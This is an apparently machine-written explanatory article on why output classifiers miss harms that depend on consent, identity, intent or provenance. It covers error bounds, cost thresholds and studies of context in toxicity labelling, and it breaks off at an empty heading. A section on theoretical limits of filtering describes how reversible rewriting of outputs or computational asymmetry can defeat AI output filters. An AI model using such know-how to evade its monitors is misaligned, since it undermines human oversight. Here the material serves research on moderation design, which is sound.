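# What output classifiers cannot see: harms that depend on consent, identity, intent or provenance

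## What does an output classifier see, and what does it miss?

An output classifier is a program that scores a finished piece of content and triggers blocking, removal or human review when the score passes a set level. The content may be text, an image, a video or an audio recording, and it may come from a generative AI model or from a person uploading a file. Social media platforms and AI developers both rely on output classifiers because no staff could review everything that people post and models produce. The score is based only on the content itself, not on the circumstances in which someone made or shared it. That is enough to identify some harms, but others depend on those circumstances.

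A woman might post an intimate photograph of herself to her own account on a site that allows nudity. Or she might send the file only to her partner, who posts it on the same site after they separate. The two uploads are identical pixel for pixel, but only the second is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means intimate pictures or video of a person made or shared without that person's consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses the term for both camera images and AI-generated ones. The term avoids the older label "revenge porn", which scholars have often criticised. Synthetic NCII is NCII that someone generated or altered with AI, including "undressed" photographs of real people.

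American law treats the two uploads in opposite ways. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) exempts people who publish intimate images of themselves. To convict the former partner, a prosecutor must prove that he knew or should have known she could expect privacy when he obtained the picture, that she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that he intended or caused harm. Almost none of this is visible in the photograph. Even clear signs that she posed willingly would prove little, because under the Act, agreeing to be photographed or sending the picture to one other person does not establish consent to its publication.

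### From content to verdict

Most classifiers of this kind are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They take in the artifact and return a number for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a typical one, a free service that developers can attach to their applications. It accepts text and images and, for each of 13 categories, returns a score from 0 to 1 for the model's confidence that the content belongs there. For a single frame of a war film, it returns 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to 0 for sexual content, and it flags the frame.

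The threshold is the score at which something happens. In symbols, the system flags artifact *x* in category *k* when

*s*ₖ(*x*) ≥ *τ*ₖ

where *s*ₖ is the score and *τ*ₖ the threshold for that category. Developers can set thresholds quite finely: *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for models that handle both text and images, has separate ones for requests and responses, and again for text alone and text with pictures. What follows a flag is a further choice. An application that uses PGuard may report the flagged passage, interrupt the model or steer it elsewhere. On the social network Bluesky, as Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, describe, each label carries a default action: hide the post, put a warning in front of it, or merely show the label. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and not as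 automatic blocking decisions.

The formula includes no information about the uploader, so two identical files get the same score and, at any threshold, the same action. The system therefore either allows both the woman's upload and her former partner's or blocks both.

A classifier can flag a harmless artifact, which is a false positive, or pass a harmful one, which is a false negative. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, tell developers to weigh these errors against each other. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Both copies of the photograph get the same score, so any threshold gets one of them wrong. If the threshold is below that score, the site removes both copies, and the woman's own post is a false positive. If it is above, both copies stay up, and the former partner's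 post is a false negative.

Even a perfect nudity detector would give both copies the same high score, and it would be right about the nudity both times. The error arises when a site uses that score to decide whether an image is NCII. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with the information it is given, is above zero for pairs like this one. None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's service concerns consent, the identity of the person shown or the origin of the file. One mentions intent, but it covers people who express an intention to harm themselves, which a text can contain.

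*BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of supervision systems, distinguishes input moderation, which detects harmful requests, from output moderation, which detects harmful responses. An output classifier can also read the user's prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, scores a response using the prompt and a short policy text. The prompt adds context, but only what the user chose to type, and an uploaded photograph comes with no prompt.

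Unlike a classifier, hash matching recognises a file that someone has already judged and makes no fresh assessment of its content. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026), an announcement by the British communications regulator, describes it as converting harmful images into digital fingerprints, or hashes, storing these in a database and comparing later uploads with them. If the woman has reported the photograph, a match can stop her former partner's upload, but the judgement came from her rather than from analysis of the image, and the same match would stop her own upload too. Reviewers may still have to look at a match. Under Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), if nobody has verified the hash, they decide whether the file is an intimate image, which they can do by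 looking at it.

### Four hidden facts

The photograph is one example of an artifact whose harmfulness depends on a hidden fact, meaning a fact that cannot be determined from the artifact itself. The hidden facts that come up repeatedly are consent, identity, intent and provenance.

Whether the photograph is harmful depends on consent, which the U.S. Congress defined as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. That authorization happens between people, perhaps months before the upload, and a smile in the photograph doesn't rule out a threat made off camera.

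Some harms depend on whether the person in an image is real. A realistic nude made by an image generator exposes nobody if the face is invented. If the face belongs to a real woman, the image is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, and without her consent it is also synthetic NCII. The American ban on intimate "digital forgeries" accordingly applies only to an identifiable individual, someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, appears in the image. A classifier might recognise a film star, but it cannot tell from the image that the face or birthmark belongs to a private person. The people who could tell are mostly those who know her.

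A tester hired by a company and a thief can use the same program to probe its network for weak points, with different intent. OpenAI announced a scheme to give vetted security workers fuller access to its models in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which offers the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example that might lead to a patch or a break-in. The scheme's help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, describes the intended use as defensive work on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test. The program's code does not show whether the user has that ownership or authorisation. Authorisation is a kind of consent given by the network's owner, so the tester's case depends on more than intent.

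Provenance is where an artifact came from, who made or altered it, and how. A video of a shelled apartment block is evidence of an attack if a resident filmed it that morning, but propaganda if it comes from another war and the person posting it presents it as today's news. The war-film frame that scored 0.86 for violence is another example, because an indistinguishable frame from a real battlefield would get the same score.

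Whether an output is harmful can depend on several of these facts. To judge an "undressed" photograph, a moderator needs to know whether the woman is real and, if she is, whether she agreed.

### Three ways for context to be missing

People in the field often attribute such failures to a lack of context, but that phrase covers three situations that need different remedies.

Sometimes the context that reveals a harm is right beside the artifact, but the classifier does not receive it. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025) quotes sexual posts on Reddit with captions such as "She doesn't know I'm posting this". A classifier that receives only the picture misses the caption. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generated street scene, with no violence and no recognisable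 person, that becomes a threat when someone posts it with the words "I know your address". In a conversation, the missing context may be an earlier message. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users publicly on the platform X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) keeps each exchange together as earlier context, request and reply, because the reply alone does not always reveal the harm. For example, a picture of a woman in a costume can look harmless to someone who doesn't know that a stranger asked for it under her photograph.

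Engineers can address this by giving the classifier the caption or the thread, but that helps only as far as the text can be trusted. A caption that admits to non-consent is fairly strong evidence, though it could be part of consensual role-play. A caption that claims consent is weaker evidence because anyone can write one.

In other cases the context exists, but only people outside the site know it. The woman and her former partner know whether she agreed to publication, but the site may hold no caption, message or file that shows it. The tester's contract may be only at the client's office. Giving the classifier more of the post doesn't supply this context, and a human reviewer who sees the same screen lacks it too. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), speaking about reviewers' work, described "context that you might not actually have access to". The site needs someone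 who knows the facts to report them, and it needs a reason to believe that person. The Integrity Institute (2026), in a comment to the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, called the harms of intimate imagery and impersonation "inherently contextual" and emphasized the route from users' reports to human review.

The hardest case is when the harm depends on what someone does later, because the relevant context does not exist yet. When the generator produced the street scene, there was no caption and possibly no plan to write one. The photograph of the woman was harmless on the day she sent it. A security tester may write a scanner for a legitimate job and use it on a stranger's network a year later. François and colleagues observe that a user's intent is difficult to discern and may shift over time. More information cannot establish what someone will do in the future, but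 a developer can estimate how likely misuse is or arrange to trace it after it happens. Guan and colleagues propose tracing it with signed identifiers embedded in generated images.

Which of these situations applies depends partly on where the classifier is used. When a company's image generator produces the image, the threatening caption has not been written yet, so the company's classifier cannot check it. When the image later appears on a platform, the caption is in the post, so the platform can supply it to its classifier.

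### Harms that content nearly settles

Much harmful content does damage almost regardless of who posts it or why, such as a list of working usernames and passwords for a bank's customers on a public forum. The text does not show whether the passwords still work, but the bank can check that without knowing anyone's motives. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in one announcement, treating the search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and stealing credentials as clearly malicious.

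The same contrast exists in sexual imagery. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) objects to governance frameworks that treat intimate images of adults and child sexual abuse material as one category. Consent "is not debatable" with a child, and American federal law prohibits any sexually explicit depiction of a minor, regardless of who made it or what anyone agreed to. The age of the person shown can still be uncertain, especially near 18, but it is often visible. Police can therefore keep databases of known illegal images for detection tools to use. A comparable database for adults is harder to build because two equally explicit images could differ only in whether the person shown consented.

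## How accurate can a classifier be when the deciding fact is hidden?

The accuracy a classifier can reach depends on how often the same content is harmful. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a piece of content *x* is harmful, given only what the classifier receives. If the woman and her former partner upload the same photograph equally often, the best estimate a classifier can make from the file alone is *p*(*x*) = 0.5. For a picture of an empty kitchen, *p*(*x*) is close to 0.

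If the classifier flags *x*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*(*x*), and if it passes *x*, it is wrong with probability *p*(*x*). The best possible classifier takes the smaller of these risks each time. Averaging that smaller risk over all the artifacts that arrive gives the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*))]

Here E stands for the average. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, use this formula to estimate how close current image classifiers are to the best achievable error. That best achievable error is very low for some tasks, since one classifier of handwritten digits gets only 0.21% wrong. They expect it to be higher for medical images, where even specialists can disagree about the right label.

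The smaller of *p*(*x*) and 1 − *p*(*x*) is zero only when *p*(*x*) is 0 or 1. The Bayes error is therefore zero if every artifact is either always harmful or always harmless, and above zero if some share of them could be harmful in one case and harmless in another. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. Only someone who knows how the photographer took it can be certain which animal it shows.

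More training data and larger models do not lower this floor. They help a classifier estimate *p*(*x*) more precisely, but if the true value is 0.5, even a perfect estimate leaves the classifier wrong half the time. A large model might memorise which pictures in its training set were non-consensual and make no errors on them, but that would not help it classify new pictures.

More information about each case does lower the floor. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes two sets of labels for the same collection of small pictures. The original labels came, in effect, from people who saw the pictures at full size. For the second set, around 50 people labelled each picture after it had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and their answers were less certain. When researchers treated these votes as *p*(*x*),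 the formula gave a "minimum" error higher than the error an existing classifier had already achieved. The votes measured how unsure people were, which can differ from how much the pixels reveal. Likewise, a camera angle that suggests covert filming may be evidence about consent even if a reviewer overlooks it, so *p*(*x*) can vary from picture to picture.

### An invented example with 10,000 images

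The numbers in this example are invented. A site receives 10,000 intimate images, of which 200 are non-consensual. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the pictures themselves give no clue about consent. Of the 10,000 images, 100 have a hostile caption, and 60 of those 100 are non-consensual. The other 9,900 images include the remaining 140 non-consensual ones. The caption is a proxy signal, which is something observable that serves as evidence of a hidden fact. Moderators do use such captions in practice.

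For a captioned image, *p* is 60/100, or 0.6. For an uncaptioned image, it is 140/9,900, or about 0.014. The most accurate rule is therefore to flag the captioned images and pass the rest. This rule wrongly flags 40 images and misses 140, for a total of 180 mistakes in 10,000. The Bayes error is 1.8%, so no classifier with the same information can be more than 98.2% accurate.

The rule catches only 30% of the abuse, even though that figure sounds excellent. To catch more, the site has to remove uncaptioned images, and it can't tell which of those are abusive.

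| Rule | Non-consensual images caught | Consensual images removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 0 of 200 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Remove captioned images | 60 of 200 | 40 | 98.2% |
| Also remove other images at random until half the abuse is gone | 100 of 200 | about 2,830 | about 71% |
| Remove everything | 200 of 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |

Catching all the abuse means also removing all 9,800 consensual images. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a site that removed nothing would score 98.0%, nearly as high as the best rule. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain that when the class of interest makes up about 1% of the data, an ordinary classifier will probably assign everything to the other class. They add that this is often the right thing to do if the only goal is accuracy.

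Accuracy also changes with the mix of images in the test. On a test set with equal numbers of consensual and non-consensual images, the caption rule would be right only 64.8% of the time, because it would miss 70% of the non-consensual images. But the caption would look more reliable than it is on the site. Almost 99% of the captioned images in the balanced set would be non-consensual, compared with 60% on the site, where consensual images are far more common. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for converting a probability from one mix to another. Without that conversion, a developer will remove captioned images with too much confidence that they are non-consensual.

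Two moderation systems can also have similar accuracy but make very different mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models on a balanced selection of items from seven safety benchmarks. Google's Gemma-2-9B classified 82.7% of the items correctly, and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 84.7%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed under 8% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged about 6% and missed 25%. Which model is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

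### When is removal worth the cost?

Let *C*ₘ be the cost of a miss, meaning a harmful image that stays up, and *C*ᵣ the cost of a wrong removal. If the site passes an image, the expected cost is *p* × *C*ₘ. If it flags the image, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*ᵣ. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* × *C*ₘ > (1 − *p*) × *C*ᵣ

which is the same as

*C*ₘ / *C*ᵣ > (1 − *p*) / *p*

For captioned images, the right-hand side is 40/60, or about 0.67, so the site should remove them even if it considers a wrong removal somewhat worse than a miss. For uncaptioned images, it is 9,760/140, or about 70, so removing them makes sense only if a miss is more than about 70 times as bad as a wrong removal. The site would then have to remove all of them, because the classifier can't tell them apart.

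Under this rule a site may remove an image that is probably consensual. Elkan illustrates the general point with a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the possible loss far outweighs the annoyance to the customer. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, states the same rule for content moderation as a threshold: remove when *p* is above *C*ᵣ / (*C*ₘ + *C*ᵣ). If wrongly keeping an image is 70 times as bad as wrongly removing one, the threshold is 1/71, or 1.4%. A developer who uses the formula to choose a policy still has to decide how bad each mistake is.

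The same rule can be used to choose between Hu's two models, if their error rates stay the same outside the benchmark. When half of all items are harmful, Gemma's many false alarms are worth accepting once a miss is about 1.2 times as bad as a wrong removal. When only 2% are harmful, as in the invented example, a miss has to be about 60 times as bad, because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1 and the false alarms add up.

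All of this assumes that the site knows *p*, but a classifier's score can be far from *p*. Yadav tested an inexpensive commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each rated by several people. When the model gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of the human raters agreed. On a random sample of ordinary comments, the average gap between score and human rating was 0.33, which a standard statistical correction reduced to 0.13.

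A classifier's scores can match real frequencies, a property called calibration, and still be useless for choosing between images. Ushio and colleagues note that a classifier can be calibrated by giving every case the same average probability. On the invented site, where 2% of the images are non-consensual, a model that gave every image a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but could not separate abusive images from the rest.

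A site can also send difficult cases to a person. Yadav includes this as a third option with a fixed cost, and it is the best choice when that cost is lower than both the expected cost of passing the item and the expected cost of removing it. The calculation treats the reviewer's decision as final. That is reasonable for much of what Yadav studied, since people may disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, and someone with authority can decide what the site will allow. But a reviewer's decision cannot establish whether a woman agreed to publication. A reviewer who has only an uncaptioned image also faces a probability of 0.014, so the site pays for the review without learning anything new.

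### A ceiling on what any classifier can detect

Accuracy depends on how common the abuse is, but there is another limit that doesn't. It concerns the true-positive rate (the share of harmful artifacts that a classifier flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless artifacts that it flags). A useful classifier has a large gap between the two. Flagging everything makes both rates 100%, and flagging at random makes them equal, so the gap is zero in both cases.

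The largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the harmful and harmless classes. Write *P*₁(*A*) for the share of harmful artifacts that fall in some set *A*, and *P*₀(*A*) for the share of harmless artifacts that do. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between these two shares for any choice of *A*:

TV = max |*P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*)|

The artifacts that a classifier flags are one such set. For that set, *P*₁(*A*) is the true-positive rate and *P*₀(*A*) is the false-positive rate, so the difference between them cannot exceed TV. This holds for every classifier that receives the same information.

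In the invented example, captioned images make up 60/200, or 30%, of the non-consensual class and 40/9,800, or about 0.4%, of the consensual class. The total variation distance (TV) is the difference, about 0.296. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting classification mistakes, proves that the lowest possible sum of the miss and false-alarm rates is 1 − TV. Removing all captioned images achieves this minimum, with a miss rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. A site that refuses to remove more than 1% of consensual images therefore cannot catch more than about 31% of the non-consensual ones, whichever classifier it uses.

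A new proxy signal can raise the ceiling. Suppose the site also checks account age and finds that 500 of the uncaptioned images came from accounts opened that day, 50 of them non-consensual. If it removes those 500 as well as the captioned images, it catches 110 of the 200 non-consensual images, or 55%, and removes 490 of the 9,800 consensual ones, or 5%. The ceiling rises from 0.296 to 0.50.

However, the Bayes error stays at 1.8%, because nine out of ten images from the new accounts are consensual and a classifier that aims for accuracy would still pass them. Account age is still useful, though accuracy alone would not show it. Under the cost rule, removing the images from new accounts is worthwhile if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a wrong removal. For images with neither signal, the required ratio rises from about 70 to about 103, because a smaller share of them is abusive.

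Additional information can never lower the maximum possible accuracy, since a classifier could ignore it. But a signal that is equally common in both classes, such as camera brand, may not raise that maximum.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the same inequality to a provenance question, whether a student or an AI model wrote an essay. In Garland's illustration, 10% of students write so much like an AI model that the distance between their essays and the model's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must then flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students. Across all students, the false-positive rate is at least 7.5%, even if the detector flags no other honest essays. Nobody has directly measured either the 10% or the 0.05. But if some students do write this much like a model, a better detector would not solve the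 problem, while more evidence might, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student.

A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. On the invented site, the caption rule wrongly removes only 0.4% of consensual images, including all 40 that had a hostile caption. The people who posted those 40 may have been engaged in role-play.

### Limits on what a filter can compute

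Researchers have also proved limits that apply even when the text contains everything that decides the case. Either no program can work out the answer in every case, or none can do so quickly enough. When the case depends on consent, the text doesn't contain the deciding fact, and even unlimited computing power would not supply it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output of a language model. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that if the model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text is forbidden.

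One direction is simple, because such an algorithm can itself serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden. They can try prompts and random settings one by one until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. Then they run the guard on it. This procedure is an algorithm for deciding whether any given text is forbidden. An undecidable policy has no such algorithm by definition, so it cannot have an exact guard.

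A program can enforce a list of banned phrases by searching for each one, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever perform some harmful action. A program might carry out a long calculation first and perform the harmful action only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will end. A ban on such harmful programs is therefore undecidable. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. It may be better to watch the program while it runs. A monitor that observes every action and can stop each one can prevent a listed harmful action without having to predict what the program will do.

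Amer and colleagues note that if outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists in principle. They also state that their theorem sets no lower bound on average error. For any pattern of use, some finite list of texts covers almost everything the model will produce. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on that list never passes a forbidden text, and with a long enough list it blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. However, no general method can construct such a guard for every undecidable policy. A low average error is also less reassuring when an adversary is looking for cases the guard gets wrong.

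Hidden consent differs on both points. It keeps the average error from falling below a minimum, 1.8% in the invented example, even though the number of possible image files of a given size is finite. And a ban on non-consensual images is not a policy in Amer and colleagues' sense, because it does not pick out a fixed set of files. The same file may be permitted or forbidden depending on who posts it.

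An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to this problem. It first applies Rice's theorem to outputs that contain programs. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program's behaviour is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and output length.

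Their second theorem does cover outputs of limited length, and it depends on what the recipient knows, which, like consent, is a fact outside the text. It assumes that a model can rewrite its output according to any reversible rule a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which rules the user can reverse. It counts a text as forbidden if the user can turn it back into forbidden content. Any innocent-looking text could then be forbidden content in another form, so a filter can be certain of blocking all forbidden texts only by blocking everything, unless the policy permits everything to begin with. The theorem does not contradict Amer and colleagues' exception for short outputs, because they fix the set of forbidden texts in advance, regardless of who reads them.

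The assumptions are demanding, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that existing models may not follow every rewriting instruction correctly, although they expect external tools to help. They also point out that people can sometimes combine individually harmless outputs into something harmful.

Even where an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. Their main cryptographic assumption is that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a certain minimum amount of computation to solve. The theorems also rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that both exist but have not proved it.

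The first theorem shows that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from harmless ones if the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The speed condition matters because companies usually choose filters much smaller than the models they protect, to save time and money.

The second theorem concerns outputs. It holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, provided that the filter is still efficient, meaning that its running time does not explode as texts get longer. The theorem also requires the harm to be hard to judge, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. In their proof, measuring the harm may take far more computation than either the model or the filter can perform. They note that if harm were easy to recognise in an output, building an output filter would be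 trivial.

Both theorems show that such models exist, not that any particular product is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may seem contrived. But they argue that an outside body imposing a filter without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so a single exception rules out a guarantee. Like Amer and colleagues' result, this doesn't show how often a filter fails in ordinary use, which can only be established by measurement.

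## How much classifier error comes from missing context?

Researchers can measure part of the effect of context by having people label the same posts with and without the surrounding conversation. If seeing the conversation changes a post's label, a classifier that receives only the post will probably mislabel it. Several groups ran such experiments on toxic or abusive comments in 2020 and 2021. They used earlier messages from the same thread as context, which a platform already holds, so their results don't cover facts that only people outside the site know, such as whether a woman agreed to have a photograph published.

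### Labelling the same posts with and without context

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw each comment alone, while a separate group also saw the discussion's title and the comment it replied to. Three people in each group rated the toxicity of every comment, and the researchers averaged the ratings and rounded them to a yes or no. A comment like "Great argument!" is hard to judge alone because it may be sarcastic if it replied to an insult.

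The two groups disagreed about 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic in context and four became harmless, so the toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4%. A split of nine to four is weak evidence that context generally makes comments seem more toxic, but a larger set of 20,000 comments showed the same pattern. Raters called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw them alone, and 1.5% of another 10,000 when they saw the context. Because these were different comments, the larger set can't show how many individual labels would change.

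A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), found an effect in the opposite direction. It used 10,000 comments on news articles from the Civil Comments archive, which already held ratings from people who had seen each comment alone. The researchers had five new people rate each comment alongside the one it replied to. "Keep the hell out", for example, sounds hostile until you learn that it answers a question about a film's title.

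The score for each comment was the share of raters who found it toxic. With the parent visible, the score fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. But when the researchers converted the scores to a yes or no, only 5.3% of the labels changed, much as on Wikipedia. Some of the score changes also have nothing to do with context, because the two sets of ratings came from different people and, by the paper's account, the archive had ten raters per comment while the new round had five. For example, one vote in ten gives a score of 10%, which five raters cannot produce.

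Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the Wikipedia study, although perceived toxicity rose in that study and fell in theirs.

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found the largest effect. They had crowd workers judge 8,018 reply tweets, first with the preceding conversation and about three months later without it. Both rounds drew on the same pool of workers, which removes one weakness of the other two designs. The workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they saw them alone, but only 800 (10%) in context.

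Much of the difference came from swearing. One user joked about having to make an angry phone call, and another replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now." Without the joke, the reply looks aggressive. Across the whole set, the association between profanity and the abusive label was 0.77 for tweets judged alone and 0.39 in context, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People who see only the tweet apparently judge it by its vocabulary, as a simple classifier does.

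### Why the studies disagree about direction

The opposite results are compatible because they depend heavily on how many posts raters considered toxic without context. On Wikipedia, raters considered only 11 of the 250 comments toxic without context, so context could clear at most 11 but could lead raters to label any of the other 239 toxic. On Twitter, context could clear up to 1,472 tweets. The table separates labels that changed to toxic from those that changed to non-toxic. The Twitter split follows from the totals in Menini and colleagues and a later count of 1,070 changed labels.

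| Study | Posts | Labels that changed | Toxic alone, harmless in context | Harmless alone, toxic in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | 4 of 11 | 9 of 239 (3.8%) |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | about 5.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 13.3% | 871 of 1,472 (59%) | 199 of 6,546 (3.0%) |

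In both studies with a full breakdown, 3 to 4% of apparently harmless posts turned out to be toxic in context, while a much larger share of apparently toxic posts were harmless. That share was 4 out of 11 in one study and 59% in the other, though 11 posts are too few to compare the two rates. Context should therefore reduce the number of posts counted as toxic on a platform where many look abusive at first sight, and may raise it where almost none do.

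A classifier trained on the labels the Twitter workers gave without seeing the thread could reproduce those labels perfectly and still make many errors. Judged against the labels given in context, 59% of the tweets it flagged would be false positives, and it would miss 199 of the 800 abusive tweets.

### How many changed labels really needed context?

Some labels change because raters are inconsistent. To examine this for *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), one of the three researchers read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and sorted them by the reason for the change.

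Raters needed context in 55% of the cases. In 21%, the raters who saw only the tweet misjudged it, and in 10%, the raters who saw the thread misjudged it, perhaps because the thread's tone misled them. The remaining 14% were unclear with or without the thread, often because they referred to events that the thread did not explain. So about 590 tweets needed context, which is 7% of the whole set and roughly half the raw count. If the same 55% applies to the 871 apparent false positives, missing context accounts for about 480 of them.

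A single reader made these judgements, and another might have judged differently. The reader also looked only at labels that had changed, so the count leaves out any tweet that both rounds of raters misread because they lacked a fact from outside the thread.

Supplying the thread did not reliably help the classifiers of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving a classifier the parent comment and found no evidence that it helped. Xenos and colleagues gave parent comments to Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity-scoring service. Its error fell only on comments where context had changed the human toxicity score by at least 0.2, and there were too few of those to affect the average. Menini and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on labels assigned with context and on labels assigned without it. Its F1 score for abusive tweets, which combines precision and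 recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 when both the labels and the input ignored context, but at most 0.57 when both included it. The gap remained after the researchers gave both versions the same number of abusive examples. The high scores in the usual tests therefore came partly from an easier task, in which swearing is a good predictor of the label.

### What newer studies have added

Five years after these experiments, *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that using conversational context is still not the norm.

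Recent work supports the view that context can make a post seem either more or less harmful. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took posts about eight social groups and had a language model write a harmful and a benign conversation around each one. When context changed the labels, posts about Muslims, women and Black people tended to move from harmless to toxic, while posts about the other five groups tended to move from toxic to harmless. Both the posts and the conversations were machine-generated, so the experiment shows that context can change a judgement, but not how often it does so on a real site.

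It also tested existing moderation tools, which averaged 63.6% accuracy on the full set and 59.6% on the posts with added conversations. Accuracy here means agreement with the judgement of people who belonged to the group that the post was about.

Raters who see the parent comment are better informed, but their labels can still be wrong, because the parent may influence them in ways that have little to do with the reply's meaning. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared replies to toxic comments with replies to other comments. Raters who saw each reply alone called the first group toxic 2.48 times as often as the second, and raters who also saw the parent did so 3.36 times as often. Seeing the parent may have made some replies clearer, but its tone may also have affected raters' judgement, as Anuchitanukul and colleagues suspected in a tenth of their cases.

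### Quoting abuse in order to condemn it

People who oppose abuse often repeat it. Someone replying to a post may quote its claim that Jews are greedy and trace the claim to medieval stereotypes, so the reply contains the post's most offensive words. Philosophers of language distinguish between using a phrase, as the post does, and mentioning it, as the reply does. A classifier that relies on the words alone will flag both the post and the reply.

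*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured classifier error on rebuttals that experts had written to hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the rebuttals (± about 8 percentage points), and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9%. GPT-4 also missed fewer of the hateful statements, 20% compared with 37%, so leniency alone doesn't explain why it flagged fewer rebuttals.

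Both systems received the same text, so if one makes fewer errors of both kinds, the other's extra errors can't come from missing context. The text usually contained both the quotation and the disapproval, and Perspective failed to use them. It is harder to classify a short reply that copies the offensive phrase from the parent comment without quotation marks and adds something like "nobody should say that", because the evidence that the phrase is a quotation is in the parent comment.

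Newer models still mistake quoted hate speech for hate speech. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models on standard examples of hate speech and related speech. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 examples (16%) that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. The model's written explanations identified the text as a quotation but gave the quoted phrase as the reason for flagging it. More context would not have helped, because the model had already recognized the quotation and applied the wrong rule to it.

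These tests consist of difficult cases, so their error rates do not apply to everything people post. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tested whether quotation explained the high toxicity scores of replies that opposed hate. The researchers deleted quoted text and replaced each slur with "person", and the average scores hardly changed. In that setting, most counterspeech was probably hostile in its own words, and quotation was too rare to matter much.

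### Reclaimed slurs

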